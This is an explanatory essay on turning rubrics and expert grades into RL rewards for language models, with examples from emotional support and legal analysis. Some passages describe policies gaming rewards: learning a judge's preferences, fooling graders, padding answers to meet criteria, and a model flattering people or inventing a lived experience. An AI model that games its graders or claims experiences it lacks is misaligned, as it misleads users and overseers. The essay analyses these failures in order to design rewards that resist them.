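Experts agree most when they can point to specific words in a reply that decide the grade. For example, a reply that explores someone's experience usually contains a question about it. But to judge whether a reply communicates understanding, which EPITOME calls "interpretation", the expert has to infer what the person feels and then decide whether the supporter has understood it.

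The overall agreement of 0.29 on interpretation understates how consistently two of the three experts graded. Those two agreed with each other at 0.62, but each agreed with the third at less than 0.30, so the third apparently read the question differently. A discussion or a sharper definition might have fixed this. The split also helps explain how Gemini could match the experts better than they matched each other, since the median of three grades tends to follow the two people who agree.

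Criteria should describe acts that a grader can find in the text. "Names a feeling that the person has expressed" should work better than "shows understanding". But mentioning an act is not enough if the grader must still infer its purpose. The Lend an Ear question about paraphrasing mentions an act, yet the experts reached only 0.43, perhaps because a grader can find a paraphrase and still doubt that it demonstrates anything.

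Adding more questions about the same impression does not help much either. The Perceived Empathy scheme has separate questions about whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' answers overlapped so much that, for eight of the nine questions, answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. A rubric with all nine would count one general impression several times.

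A rubric made only of visible acts has its own danger. Suppose it rewards a reply for asking about the person's feelings, giving no unsolicited advice and keeping the focus on them. The friend whose mother died three weeks ago, and who keeps hearing that she had a good long life, could receive either of these replies:

- "I'm so sorry. Can you tell me more about how you're feeling?"
- "Three weeks, and people already want you to be grateful for the long life. You just want your mum."

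Training on this rubric would favour the first reply because it meets every criterion, even though it would fit almost any sad message. The second responds to what the friend wrote, including the irritation, but it fails the first criterion because it asks nothing. Graders would probably also disagree about the second reply because it might be wrong about the irritation.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) roughly measures how much of perceived empathy visible acts leave unexplained. The study used 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each answered by both a physician and ChatGPT. Trained coders rated 13 features of the answers, including validation, reassurance and signs of hurry, and 1,454 other people rated how empathic the answers were. The features, combined into a few broader groups, explained 62% of the variation in empathy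 ratings among the physicians' answers but only 22% among ChatGPT's. The ratings varied about equally in both sets, so a lack of variation does not explain the difference. Both percentages are imprecise because each set had only 65 answers, but the 22% is more relevant to RL, which compares a model's attempts with each other.

Visible acts are still worth grading. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably recognised replies that followed the normative criteria as more expressive of empathy, so the criteria can at least keep out poor replies. But the AI judges did worst on the criterion that matters most for this, which is whether a supporter dismissed the person's emotions. None of the three models reached a kappa above 0.17 with the experts. If dismissive replies were rare, that would partly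 explain the low kappa, but a developer still could not rely on these judges to penalise them.

### One label for three opinions

Researchers often combine several expert grades into one "correct" label and report how often a judge matches it. This match rate doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose three experts decide whether each of ten replies communicates understanding, and the majority view becomes the label. The experts all agree on six replies and split two to one on the other four.

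| | Unanimous replies matched | Split replies matched | Accuracy | Verdicts that no expert gave | Average agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| Judge B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 80% | 2 | 67% |

Both judges are 80% accurate, but comparing them with individual experts reveals a difference. Judge A departs from the label only where at least one expert did too, while Judge B twice contradicts all three experts. Judge B would be the worse choice for training because it sometimes rewards what every expert rejects. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that existing validation methods can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those selected by alternative methods.

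When a scale has more than two points, researchers often split it into "yes" and "no" to calculate an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. This also makes grading harder to evaluate, because the score can depend heavily on where they split the scale. For one comparison about whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, Kumar and colleagues got F1 scores from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 from the same grades, depending only on where they split the seven-point scale.

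### The person helped, the expert and the bystander

None of these graders took part in the conversations. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the replies. The crowd's median agreement with these recipients was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. This result alone is not enough to conclude that experts have little idea what comforts people.

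But the recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, and the experts were stricter. The researchers suspect that politeness raised the scores of both recipients and crowdworkers, which would make those two groups look more alike than they are. Weighted kappa penalises a difference in strictness even when two people rank the replies identically. If a recipient gives three replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert gives them 2, 3 and 4, their weighted kappa is about 0.13. GRPO would learn exactly the same thing from either set of grades, because it subtracts the group's average from each grade. So a kappa of 0.11 doesn't show whether the experts rank replies much as recipients do. Finding out would require comparing their rankings.

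Clinicians and patients seem to agree about which replies are more empathetic when the differences between replies are large. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians gave ChatGPT's answers at least 4 out of 5 for empathy in 45.1% of cases, compared with 4.6% for physicians' answers. In another study, 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.18 and physicians' answers 2.70. However, *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out that such studies often rely on unvalidated measures and on proxy raters, who stand in for the person with the problem.

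In the fourth study of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 148 participants described situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should reply to each. They chose a person 58.4% of the time. Most of them later rated one human reply and one AI reply, knowing which was which. On average, they rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

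The AI's advantage was much larger, about 0.8 points, when participants imagined themselves in invented situations and student research assistants wrote the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or were the best ones written by ordinary people. The size of the AI's lead therefore depends heavily on who writes the human replies. In the fourth study, participants also rated the AI on situations for which they had chosen an AI, so some of the difference may come from the situations. The human writers were strangers, so it is unclear how a friend's replies would have compared.

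*Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) found that how much empathy listeners reported feeling in a conversation did not reliably predict how much the speaker perceived. The speakers, who were describing something that had happened to them, did perceive more empathy in listeners who were generally empathic.

### When people learn that an AI wrote the reply

Ruben and colleagues also varied what people believed about the author. Each participant imagined being the patient and read one answer, with a label that was sometimes false. These are the average empathy ratings out of 5:

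| Actual author | Participants believed it was a chatbot | Participants believed it was a physician |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Labeling an answer as a chatbot's lowered its rating by 0.25 to 0.35 points, but ChatGPT's text scored about one point higher than the physicians'. Readers therefore rated ChatGPT's answers higher even when they knew which was which. However, the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and the coders found their answers far more hurried.

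In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies to their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Even among replies labelled as human, ratings fell when participants suspected that an AI had helped.

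*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a penalty for the AI label in only one of two experiments. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. About 31% of the original participants were excluded because they failed to recall their instructions, so the researchers repeated the label on every page in the second experiment. There, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and of how much the author seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08. The effects on two other parts of empathy, recognising the friend's feelings and wanting to help, did not reach the researchers' strict threshold for significance. These raters were bystanders, who may care less about who wrote the advice than someone in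 distress does.

A uniform penalty would cancel out in GRPO, as a difference in strictness does. But Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising emotional sharing and care were mainly responsible for the effect. If so, the label can change how the attempts rank. "I feel your pain" may do well with raters who don't know who wrote it and badly with a user who knows it came from software. A developer who collects blind ratings could train the policy to claim feelings that its users won't believe, so raters should see the same label as users.

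### When graders agree about advice

The experts agreed at 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply contained and at 0.69 on how much of it was unsolicited. Perceived Empathy treats practical advice as a form of support, while Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault. The experts measured advice reliably under both schemes, but their agreement does not show whether a developer should reward advice or penalise it.

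Graders can also agree because they share a bias. One of the professors had trained the junior scholar, and Gemini received a guide that discourages unsolicited advice. If communication scholars undervalue advice, for example when someone has just lost a job and needs to claim benefits by Friday, the experts and Gemini could agree closely while making the same mistake. Recruiting more experts from the same tradition would not reveal the mistake.

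None of these ratings measures whether the person was later better off, either. Recipients can report that they feel heard, but this may not be enough. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong warns that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, and that people who always turn to an AI for comfort may not learn to handle problems by themselves. The studies above did not measure whether their replies had these effects. To test this, researchers could randomly give people replies that a grader had scored high or low, and ask several weeks later how they were coping.

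## How are written criteria turned into a reward?

An AI judge that grades an attempt against a rubric produces a list of verdicts, such as "states the rule correctly" and "misses the counterargument". GRPO needs one number for each attempt, so a developer has to decide how to combine the verdicts. That decision can change which attempts training reinforces, even when every verdict is correct.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers began using rubrics for training in late 2024 and 2025, as they looked for nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without a verifiable answer. Several later projects, including some in law, build on the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

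### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and separately on about 20,000 science prompts. They did not train it on law. Their recipe has five steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one *essential*, *important*, *optional* or *pitfall* (a common mistake to avoid).
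2. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, grades each response against the criteria.
4. A program converts the grades into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

The reference answer supplies the expert knowledge. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric therefore lists the formula and the dose of 150 as essential criteria, and an explanation of why the first dose is only partial as an important one. A judge can check for these without knowing much medicine, but if the reference answer were wrong, training would reinforce the error.

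Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of doing step 4. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The researchers word pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response gets the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. PRBench subtracts points for mistakes instead. Under GRPO, the two conventions are equivalent because switching between them shifts every attempt's total by the same amount, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't change the advantages either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

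In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response together with all the criteria and their labels and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but no one can see afterwards which criterion lowered the mark. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe explicit weights as easier to interpret but harder to tune.

### What the rubrics added

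HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. For their closest comparison of training methods, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others. They used implicit aggregation to train the rubric-trained policies.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| RL with a plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
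| RL with a mark from 1 to 10, given after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL with machine-written rubrics, drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL with machine-written rubrics, drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best method beat the plain mark by 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric beat it by 7.8, and a rubric drafted without a reference did hardly better than that. The researchers also had six language models write rubrics without a reference answer, and policies trained on those rubrics all scored below 35.9%. The knowledge in the reference answer therefore seems to matter more than the checklist format, although the format also helps.

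Human-written rubrics did no better than machine-written ones, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. The 1.1-point difference is too small to favour either, since machine-written rubrics of apparently the same kind scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. In that comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so a broad list was more useful than a carefully weighted one. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls did not help because a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, found a similar weakness in machine-written rubrics, which were generally less strict than the version people had revised.

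Rubrics also made small judges more useful. Policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9% across judges of different sizes, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for policies trained on plain marks. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, which has 7 billion parameters. This could help when training needs millions of verdicts, but it may not hold in law. In the study of Korean court cases, the smallest judge barely agreed with lawyers even when it had the court's conclusions.

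In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench test, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which does not have this problem, the relative gain over training on plain marks was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Law often has the reference answer this recipe needs, in the form of a court judgment or a professor's marking scheme, but emotional support usually doesn't. A reference reply to a grieving friend records only what one writer would say to an imagined person. The notes AttuneBench's participants made about what they wanted from each reply would be a better source of criteria, but they cover just 200 conversations with eleven people.

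### How a weighted average can reward the wrong answer

Suppose a developer wants to grade answers to the legal question about the aunt who promises her nephew a stipend if he quits his job. The developer writes five criteria, uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, and has the policy write four answers. Answer B explains consideration and describes *Hamer* and *Kirksey* as authorities for each side, but never applies them to the aunt's promise. Answer C works through the aunt's motive and the matching stipend in one untidy paragraph and ignores the other side.

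| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule correctly | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Applies the rule to the facts | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Deals with the counterargument | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Has a clear format | 0.3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invents no citation | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 3.9/3.9 = 1.00 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 1.2/3.9 = 0.31 |
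| **Advantage** | | +1.21 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −1.57 |

B and C tie, although C contains a legal analysis and B doesn't. Both score above the group's average, so training makes answers like B more common. The weighted average lets a counterargument and neat headings compensate for a missing application, even when the judge makes no mistake.

A larger weight on the application would break this particular tie, but enough minor criteria could still outweigh it, and a task in Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria. The developer can instead make the application a *required* criterion and give any answer that fails it a reward of zero:

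| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1.27 | −0.98 | +0.69 | −0.98 |

Training now favours C and discourages B. But B, which states the law correctly, gets the same reward as D, which doesn't. If none of a weak policy's attempts apply the rule, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing, even if some are much better than others. The judge's mistakes also do more harm. If a judge wrongly fails one in ten of the criteria that an answer meets, and the mistakes are independent, a rubric with three required criteria gives zero to 27% of the answers that meet all three.

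The same tie can occur in emotional support. Suppose the friend whose mother died three weeks ago adds, "Some nights I don't see the point of waking up." A rubric might give 1.0 for asking whether the friend is safe, 0.7 for naming a feeling they expressed, 0.3 for sounding natural and 0.9 for avoiding unsolicited advice. A warm reply that ignores the new sentence scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, and so does an awkward reply that asks about safety but names no feeling. There is a strong case for making the safety question a required criterion here, because warmth cannot make up for overlooking someone in danger.

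Few other criteria in emotional support deserve that status. A reply can be good without naming a feeling or asking a question. Even the question about safety belongs only in rubrics for messages that call for it, since it would be jarring in an ordinary condolence. These differences are one reason to write a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of generic criteria, which worked less well because it missed what individual prompts required.

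### Criteria that depend on each other

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), includes mutually independent criteria in its definition of a rubric. The criteria for the aunt's promise are not independent. Answer B earned 0.7 for dealing with a counterargument, although it had made no argument to counter.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces such credit without always removing it. Before training starts, GEAR links each criterion to the ones it depends on. During training, it adjusts the judge's score for a criterion with one prerequisite as follows:

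adjusted score = judge's score × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *λ*)

Here *p* is the probability that the response meets the prerequisite, and *λ* is the share of credit it keeps if it doesn't. The researchers set *λ* to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If the counterargument depends strongly on the application, B keeps 20% of the 0.7 points, or 0.14. Its total falls to 2.34/3.9, or 0.60, below C's 0.74 but well above zero. If the judge is only 50% sure that an answer applies the rule, the counterargument keeps 60% of its credit, so one doubtful verdict lowers the score less.

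A third setting, *λ* = 0, is for criteria that apply only under some condition. In emotional support, for example, a penalty for advice that ignores the friend's circumstances should count only if the reply gives advice.

The experiments included PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, and two small policies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 68.4 | 69.5 |
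| Hard gating | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| GEAR | 75.2 | 76.9 |

*Hard gating* here means a criterion earns nothing when the judge marks its prerequisite as unmet. This is milder than setting the whole reward to zero, but it still did worse than ignoring the dependencies. The researchers attribute this to hard gates being brittle when the judge makes mistakes. Required criteria are therefore better reserved for things the judge can recognise reliably, which may not include a sound application of the law. GEAR's lead may be partly specific to this benchmark, since PLawBench gives credit for reasoning only if the steps follow in the right order.

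### Faults in the criteria

A good formula for combining criteria cannot make up for a bad rubric. The essay *Verifier engineering is the moat* estimates that about 70% of experts get the weights wrong on their first attempts. In one of its examples, a model has to find the dataset columns that reveal the answer it is meant to predict. Six of the rubric's ten points were for files, logistics and formatting, and only one depended on leaving out columns that did not reveal the answer. A policy could therefore earn nine points by flagging every column. A legal memo could similarly raise every stock defence. PRBench's New Hampshire rubric guards against this by deducting points for irrelevant ones.

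Overlapping criteria, like the three for one privacy argument in the New Hampshire rubric, distort the weights less visibly. The essay recommends finding criteria that pass and fail together across many attempts and merging them. This needs some care in law, because a weak policy may fail to state the rule and fail to apply it in nearly all the same answers, even though a better policy would sometimes show one skill without the other.

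A rubric can also permit only one method. PRBench gives credit for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, which is reasonable in New Hampshire because the region's federal appeals court decided the case, but elsewhere this would penalise a lawyer who made the same point with a different precedent. In emotional support, the criterion "asks an open question" rejects someone who consoles the friend by sharing a memory of their mother. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system in which language models write legal questions and rubrics for training, and an AI judge reviews them. The judge is instructed to look for criteria that test several things at once and criteria that demand a particular case without accepting an analogous one. It also treats it as a warning sign when a strong model scores no better than a weak one, since both may be guessing or the rubric may be too generous.

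A well-written criterion can still be graded wrongly. To reduce this risk, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check every criterion that has a definite value. A language model extracts the value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An AI judge grades the remaining criteria. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

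Yu and colleagues at Huawei tested the method on questions about images, charts and documents. Across three training sets, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for verifiable answers alone. Their audit of the grader is more relevant to law. On ordinary responses, the combined system and an AI judge that handled every criterion were both about 95% accurate. But on responses designed to fool the grader, the AI judge gave undeserved credit 21.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the combined system. On responses that never stated a final answer, the figures were 15.1% and 11.5%. A developer who tested only on ordinary responses would have seen no reason to prefer the combined system, but a policy in training will gradually find the responses on which the two graders differ.

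The study did not include legal analysis or emotional support. A legal rubric has some definite values, such as a filing deadline or a statute number, but a rubric for consolation has hardly any.

### Training on legal rubrics

Scale AI adapted *Rubrics as Rewards* to tax disputes. In one, a company that counts shops' inventory claimed its service was exempt from West Virginia's sales tax as "electronic data processing". The court disagreed because the customers were really paying for the counting. The rubric's criteria were whether the policy's reasoning identified this result, applied the statute's definition, explained what the customers were paying for and mentioned the court's analysis of the company's equipment. Such a rubric teaches the policy to follow the court's reasoning, because a sound but different argument for the same result would lose points.

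Scale AI trained Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 51 cases. Its accuracy at predicting outcomes rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, above the 76.92% of the much larger GPT-4.1. The test set had 41 cases, but these percentages exactly match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. If the models were scored on 39 cases, the trained model got three more right than it had before training and one more than GPT-4.1. A difference that small could easily be luck. Scale AI also sells the service it was demonstrating.

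Lee and colleagues provide better evidence from Korean courts. They compared a reward based on their trees of legal issues with one based only on predicting the court's final order. The policy trained on the issues predicted the final order more accurately than the policy trained only on the order. One likely reason is that a policy can often guess an order, while credit for each issue shows which steps led to it. However, grading took a lot of compute, since four of the eight graphics processors used in training were used only to run the judge model.

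In two projects, models trained with rubric rewards scored higher than models trained without them. *LexReward* (2026) reports that most legal RL rewards only a checkable final answer, such as a charge, a statute or a sum of money. In its experiments, this improved the final answers, but the legal basis for them stagnated or got worse. A reward model built from rubrics raised the average across five measures of legal content by 6.04 points over a model trained by imitation. In *LegalEvolver* (2026), the policy searches legal sources before predicting a judgment, and a rubric rewards good search queries. The full system averaged 61.5 points, compared with 59.9 without the rubric rewards and 58.5 without any RL, so the rubric accounted for about half of the modest gain from RL.

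The largest experiments use Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) or tasks like it. In the Stanford student project, the reward was 0.8 times the share of criteria met, plus 0.2 if the work met all of them. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes a short run of 40 steps on the same small model that the Stanford project used. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports on a much stronger model.

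| Project | Policy | Criteria met, before and after | All-pass rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students | Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3% → 67.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Harvey with Baseten | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5% → 63.0% | not given |
| Harvey with Applied Compute | GLM-5.1 | 85.3% → 91.3% | 5.9% → 12.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the projects used different judges and test tasks. Still, GRPO clearly raised the share of criteria that the small model met, but the model completed none of the students' 188 test tasks.

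It is less clear how much law the models learned. The students also wrote software that led the untrained model through classifying the task, finding sources, filling in a structured draft and repairing it. With this help, the model met 69.1% of the criteria, slightly more than it did after GRPO. Much of the improvement from training may therefore have come from a better working procedure. The students used the same AI judge for the rewards and the final test, so some of the improvement may also reflect that judge's preferences.

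Harvey's analysis found that, after training, GLM-5.1 passed 243 criteria it had previously failed because it now gave exact figures instead of rounded ones, 185 because it reliably saved a finished document, and 70 because it invented less. A law firm would certainly value these habits, which Harvey calls "real legal competence", but they are mostly those of a careful assistant in any profession. Harvey and Applied Compute also checked their judge only against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on criteria where those two models agreed. This shows that a cheap judge can imitate expensive ones, but not that lawyers would give the same verdicts.

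Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a larger run that trained Kimi K3, a leading open model, on about 1,750 tasks. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect score. The training system graded near-tied groups of attempts a second time, because a single wrong verdict could decide which attempt GRPO favoured. Harvey reports that the all-pass rate on LAB's reserved tasks, which involve producing legal documents from a client's files, rose by 9 percentage points, almost doubling. The model also improved on two other companies' tests of legal agents, which were not part of the training. But on the hard questions in PRBench, which test legal reasoning without a file of documents, its score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant.

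### Why training needs partial credit

LAB scores models by their all-pass rate, but these projects rewarded partial success. An all-pass reward would give a policy very little to learn from. For example, a policy that meets each of 60 criteria 94% of the time would complete 2.4% of tasks. At that rate, 82% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

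Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They work at the investment company Vanguard and want models to find the right financial documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping the important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. They checked an AI judge's scores against expert grades before using the judge for training.

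Despite the financial purpose, the experiment used general-knowledge questions. Each row of the table shows how often the rewards differed within a group of eight attempts, and how often the trained model found an answer in its top three documents:

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Partial credit for search results | 41.4% | 71.94% |
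| Partial credit for search results, plus the expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.00% |

Searching with the user's original question found an answer 71.91% of the time. Partial credit for search results gave the policy far more groups to learn from, but its rewrites did no better than the original question. Only the reward that included the experts' criteria produced a real improvement. Changing the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45% made little difference, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that exact weights matter less than good criteria. Two AI judges not used in training also preferred the answers from the rubric-trained models.

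A law firm or a counselling service could produce a hundred graded examples. But advising a client and consoling a friend are much broader tasks than rewriting a search query, and four criteria are unlikely to cover either one.

### Rubrics for emotional and creative writing

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to more personal kinds of writing. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics to produce Rubicon. They started with strict instructions that are easy to check, then trained for creativity and empathy, because the two kinds of goal can conflict.

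Rubicon beat the original model by an average of 5.21 points on eight open-ended benchmarks, and beat DeepSeek-V3, which is about twenty times larger, by 2.41. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition also rose by 4.17 points, so the new training did not damage its reasoning. However, the gains on the open-ended benchmarks were uneven. The model improved by 13 points on Judgemark V2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing, a skill quite different from supporting people. If the eight benchmarks count equally, the average gain on the other seven was 4.1 points.

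A rubric for good writing can conflict with good emotional support. Two models were asked when in their lives they had felt most alive. An ordinary model answered that it has no feelings, while Rubicon, trained with a rubric for plain and realistic narrative, told a vivid story about a mountain trek. The story is the better answer as fiction, but in a conversation with a lonely person it would be a false claim to a shared experience. Rubin and colleagues also found that people value expressions of shared feeling less when they believe an AI wrote them. A developer who reuses a writing rubric for emotional support would need to add a criterion against invented experiences, and probably make it required.

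Rubicon also needed rubrics against flattery and other tricks for raising the score. A rubric written before a conversation starts cannot account for what the person will reveal, so some researchers revise the criteria as the dialogue goes on.

### Finding one failure instead of listing them all

Every rubric depends on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the *critic*, to look for failures in each response. In one experiment, the policy writes a short biography, and the critic picks a claim that it predicts is false. A separate *validator* checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep learning, so as the policy stops making one kind of mistake, the critic has to find another.

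The method has the same goal as all-pass grading. A response meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a critic that always identified that criterion would make checking the others unnecessary. Real critics are imperfect, but for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, 88.9% of the facts were correct after training with the critic, compared with 86.7% after training that checked every fact. Training with the critic took about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. Training with a reward model, which involves no fact checks, gave 72.3%. Wu and colleagues also got good results on programming tasks, where nobody could list every possible test.

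They did not try the method on law or emotional support, and the validator would be the main obstacle in both. In law, a database could confirm a critic's objection that a memo relies on a repealed statute. But the critic might also object that the memo underestimates the other side's best argument, and someone would have to grade that legal judgement. The verdict would decide the whole reward, whereas in a 20-criterion rubric it would change the reward only slightly. A critic can also always find an argument that a memo left out, so the validator would have to identify which omissions matter.

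In emotional support, a critic might object that a reply to the grieving friend assumes an irritation the friend doesn't feel. Wikipedia has no information that would settle this objection. The friend could settle it, but only for a reply they had actually received, and training would require asking them thousands of times.

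## Which parts of legal reasoning can a program check?

A program that looks up a fact or repeats a calculation is harder to fool than a lawyer or an AI judge. How much of a legal answer could such a program grade? Take a memo for the New Hampshire defence lawyer whose client filmed a police officer from the driveway and now faces a wiretapping charge:

| Part of the memo | What a program can do | What remains open |
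|---|---|---|
| The client has a defence: yes or no | Compare it with an answer key | Whether the reasons are sound |
| The wiretapping statute is RSA 570-A:2 | Look up the number | Whether the memo reads the statute correctly |
| *Glik v. Cunniffe* is a 2011 federal appeals decision | Find the case in a database | Whether the case helps the client |
| The motion is due on a certain date | Recalculate the date | Whether the memo counts from the right event |
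| *Glik* also protects filming from a driveway | Nothing | Everything |
| The privacy argument is the strongest one | Nothing | Everything |

In *Glik*, a man filmed police officers making an arrest on Boston Common, a public park. The client was at home and filmed an officer searching the house. The lawyer has to argue that this difference does not matter or that it helps the client, and a program cannot look up the answer in a database.

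### Looking up citations

The most developed of these checks confirms that a case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) used the lookup service of CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, to extract 27,949 distinct citations from legal briefs. It then altered parts of some citations to test whether models could spot the false ones. Checking only the format would miss many of these false citations. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), all 12 case names that a trained model produced on one test set had the right form, but they included "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

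*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar lookup for Chinese statutes into a reward. The software extracts the name, number and quoted text of each statute that the policy cites, and finds the real statute with the most similar text. The citation counts as genuine if the name and number match and the quoted words appear in the official version. The reward is the share of citations that are genuine, or zero if the policy cites no statutes. A policy can raise that share by repeating one genuine citation. Hu and colleagues had to use an AI judge for a separate reward, which measures whether the statutes support the conclusion.

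A program can check whether an answer cites the relevant statutes if someone has already listed them. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) gives up to 1 point for format, up to 0.5 for citing only laws supplied in the prompt, and up to 1 for matching the list of correct laws. But such a list is another answer key, and it can leave out equally suitable laws.

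Adding more checks does not necessarily help. Hu and colleagues tried six extra rewards, such as for format, style and genuine citations. Training with all six at once gave an average score of 0.767 on a benchmark of Chinese judgments, compared with 0.768 when they rewarded only the task. Using the extra rewards one at a time, and dropping each when it stopped helping, gave 0.779.

### An answer key with a judge

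Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, combined an answer key with an AI judge. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law, mostly from JEC-QA, a public collection of 26,365. The policy first imitated about 17,000 worked solutions, most of them by DeepSeek-R1, and then practised on 8,000 questions with GRPO and this reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

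The accuracy score is 1 if the policy chooses the right options and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags. For legal validity, an AI judge scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 based on whether it analyses every option, cites laws properly, and applies a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion.

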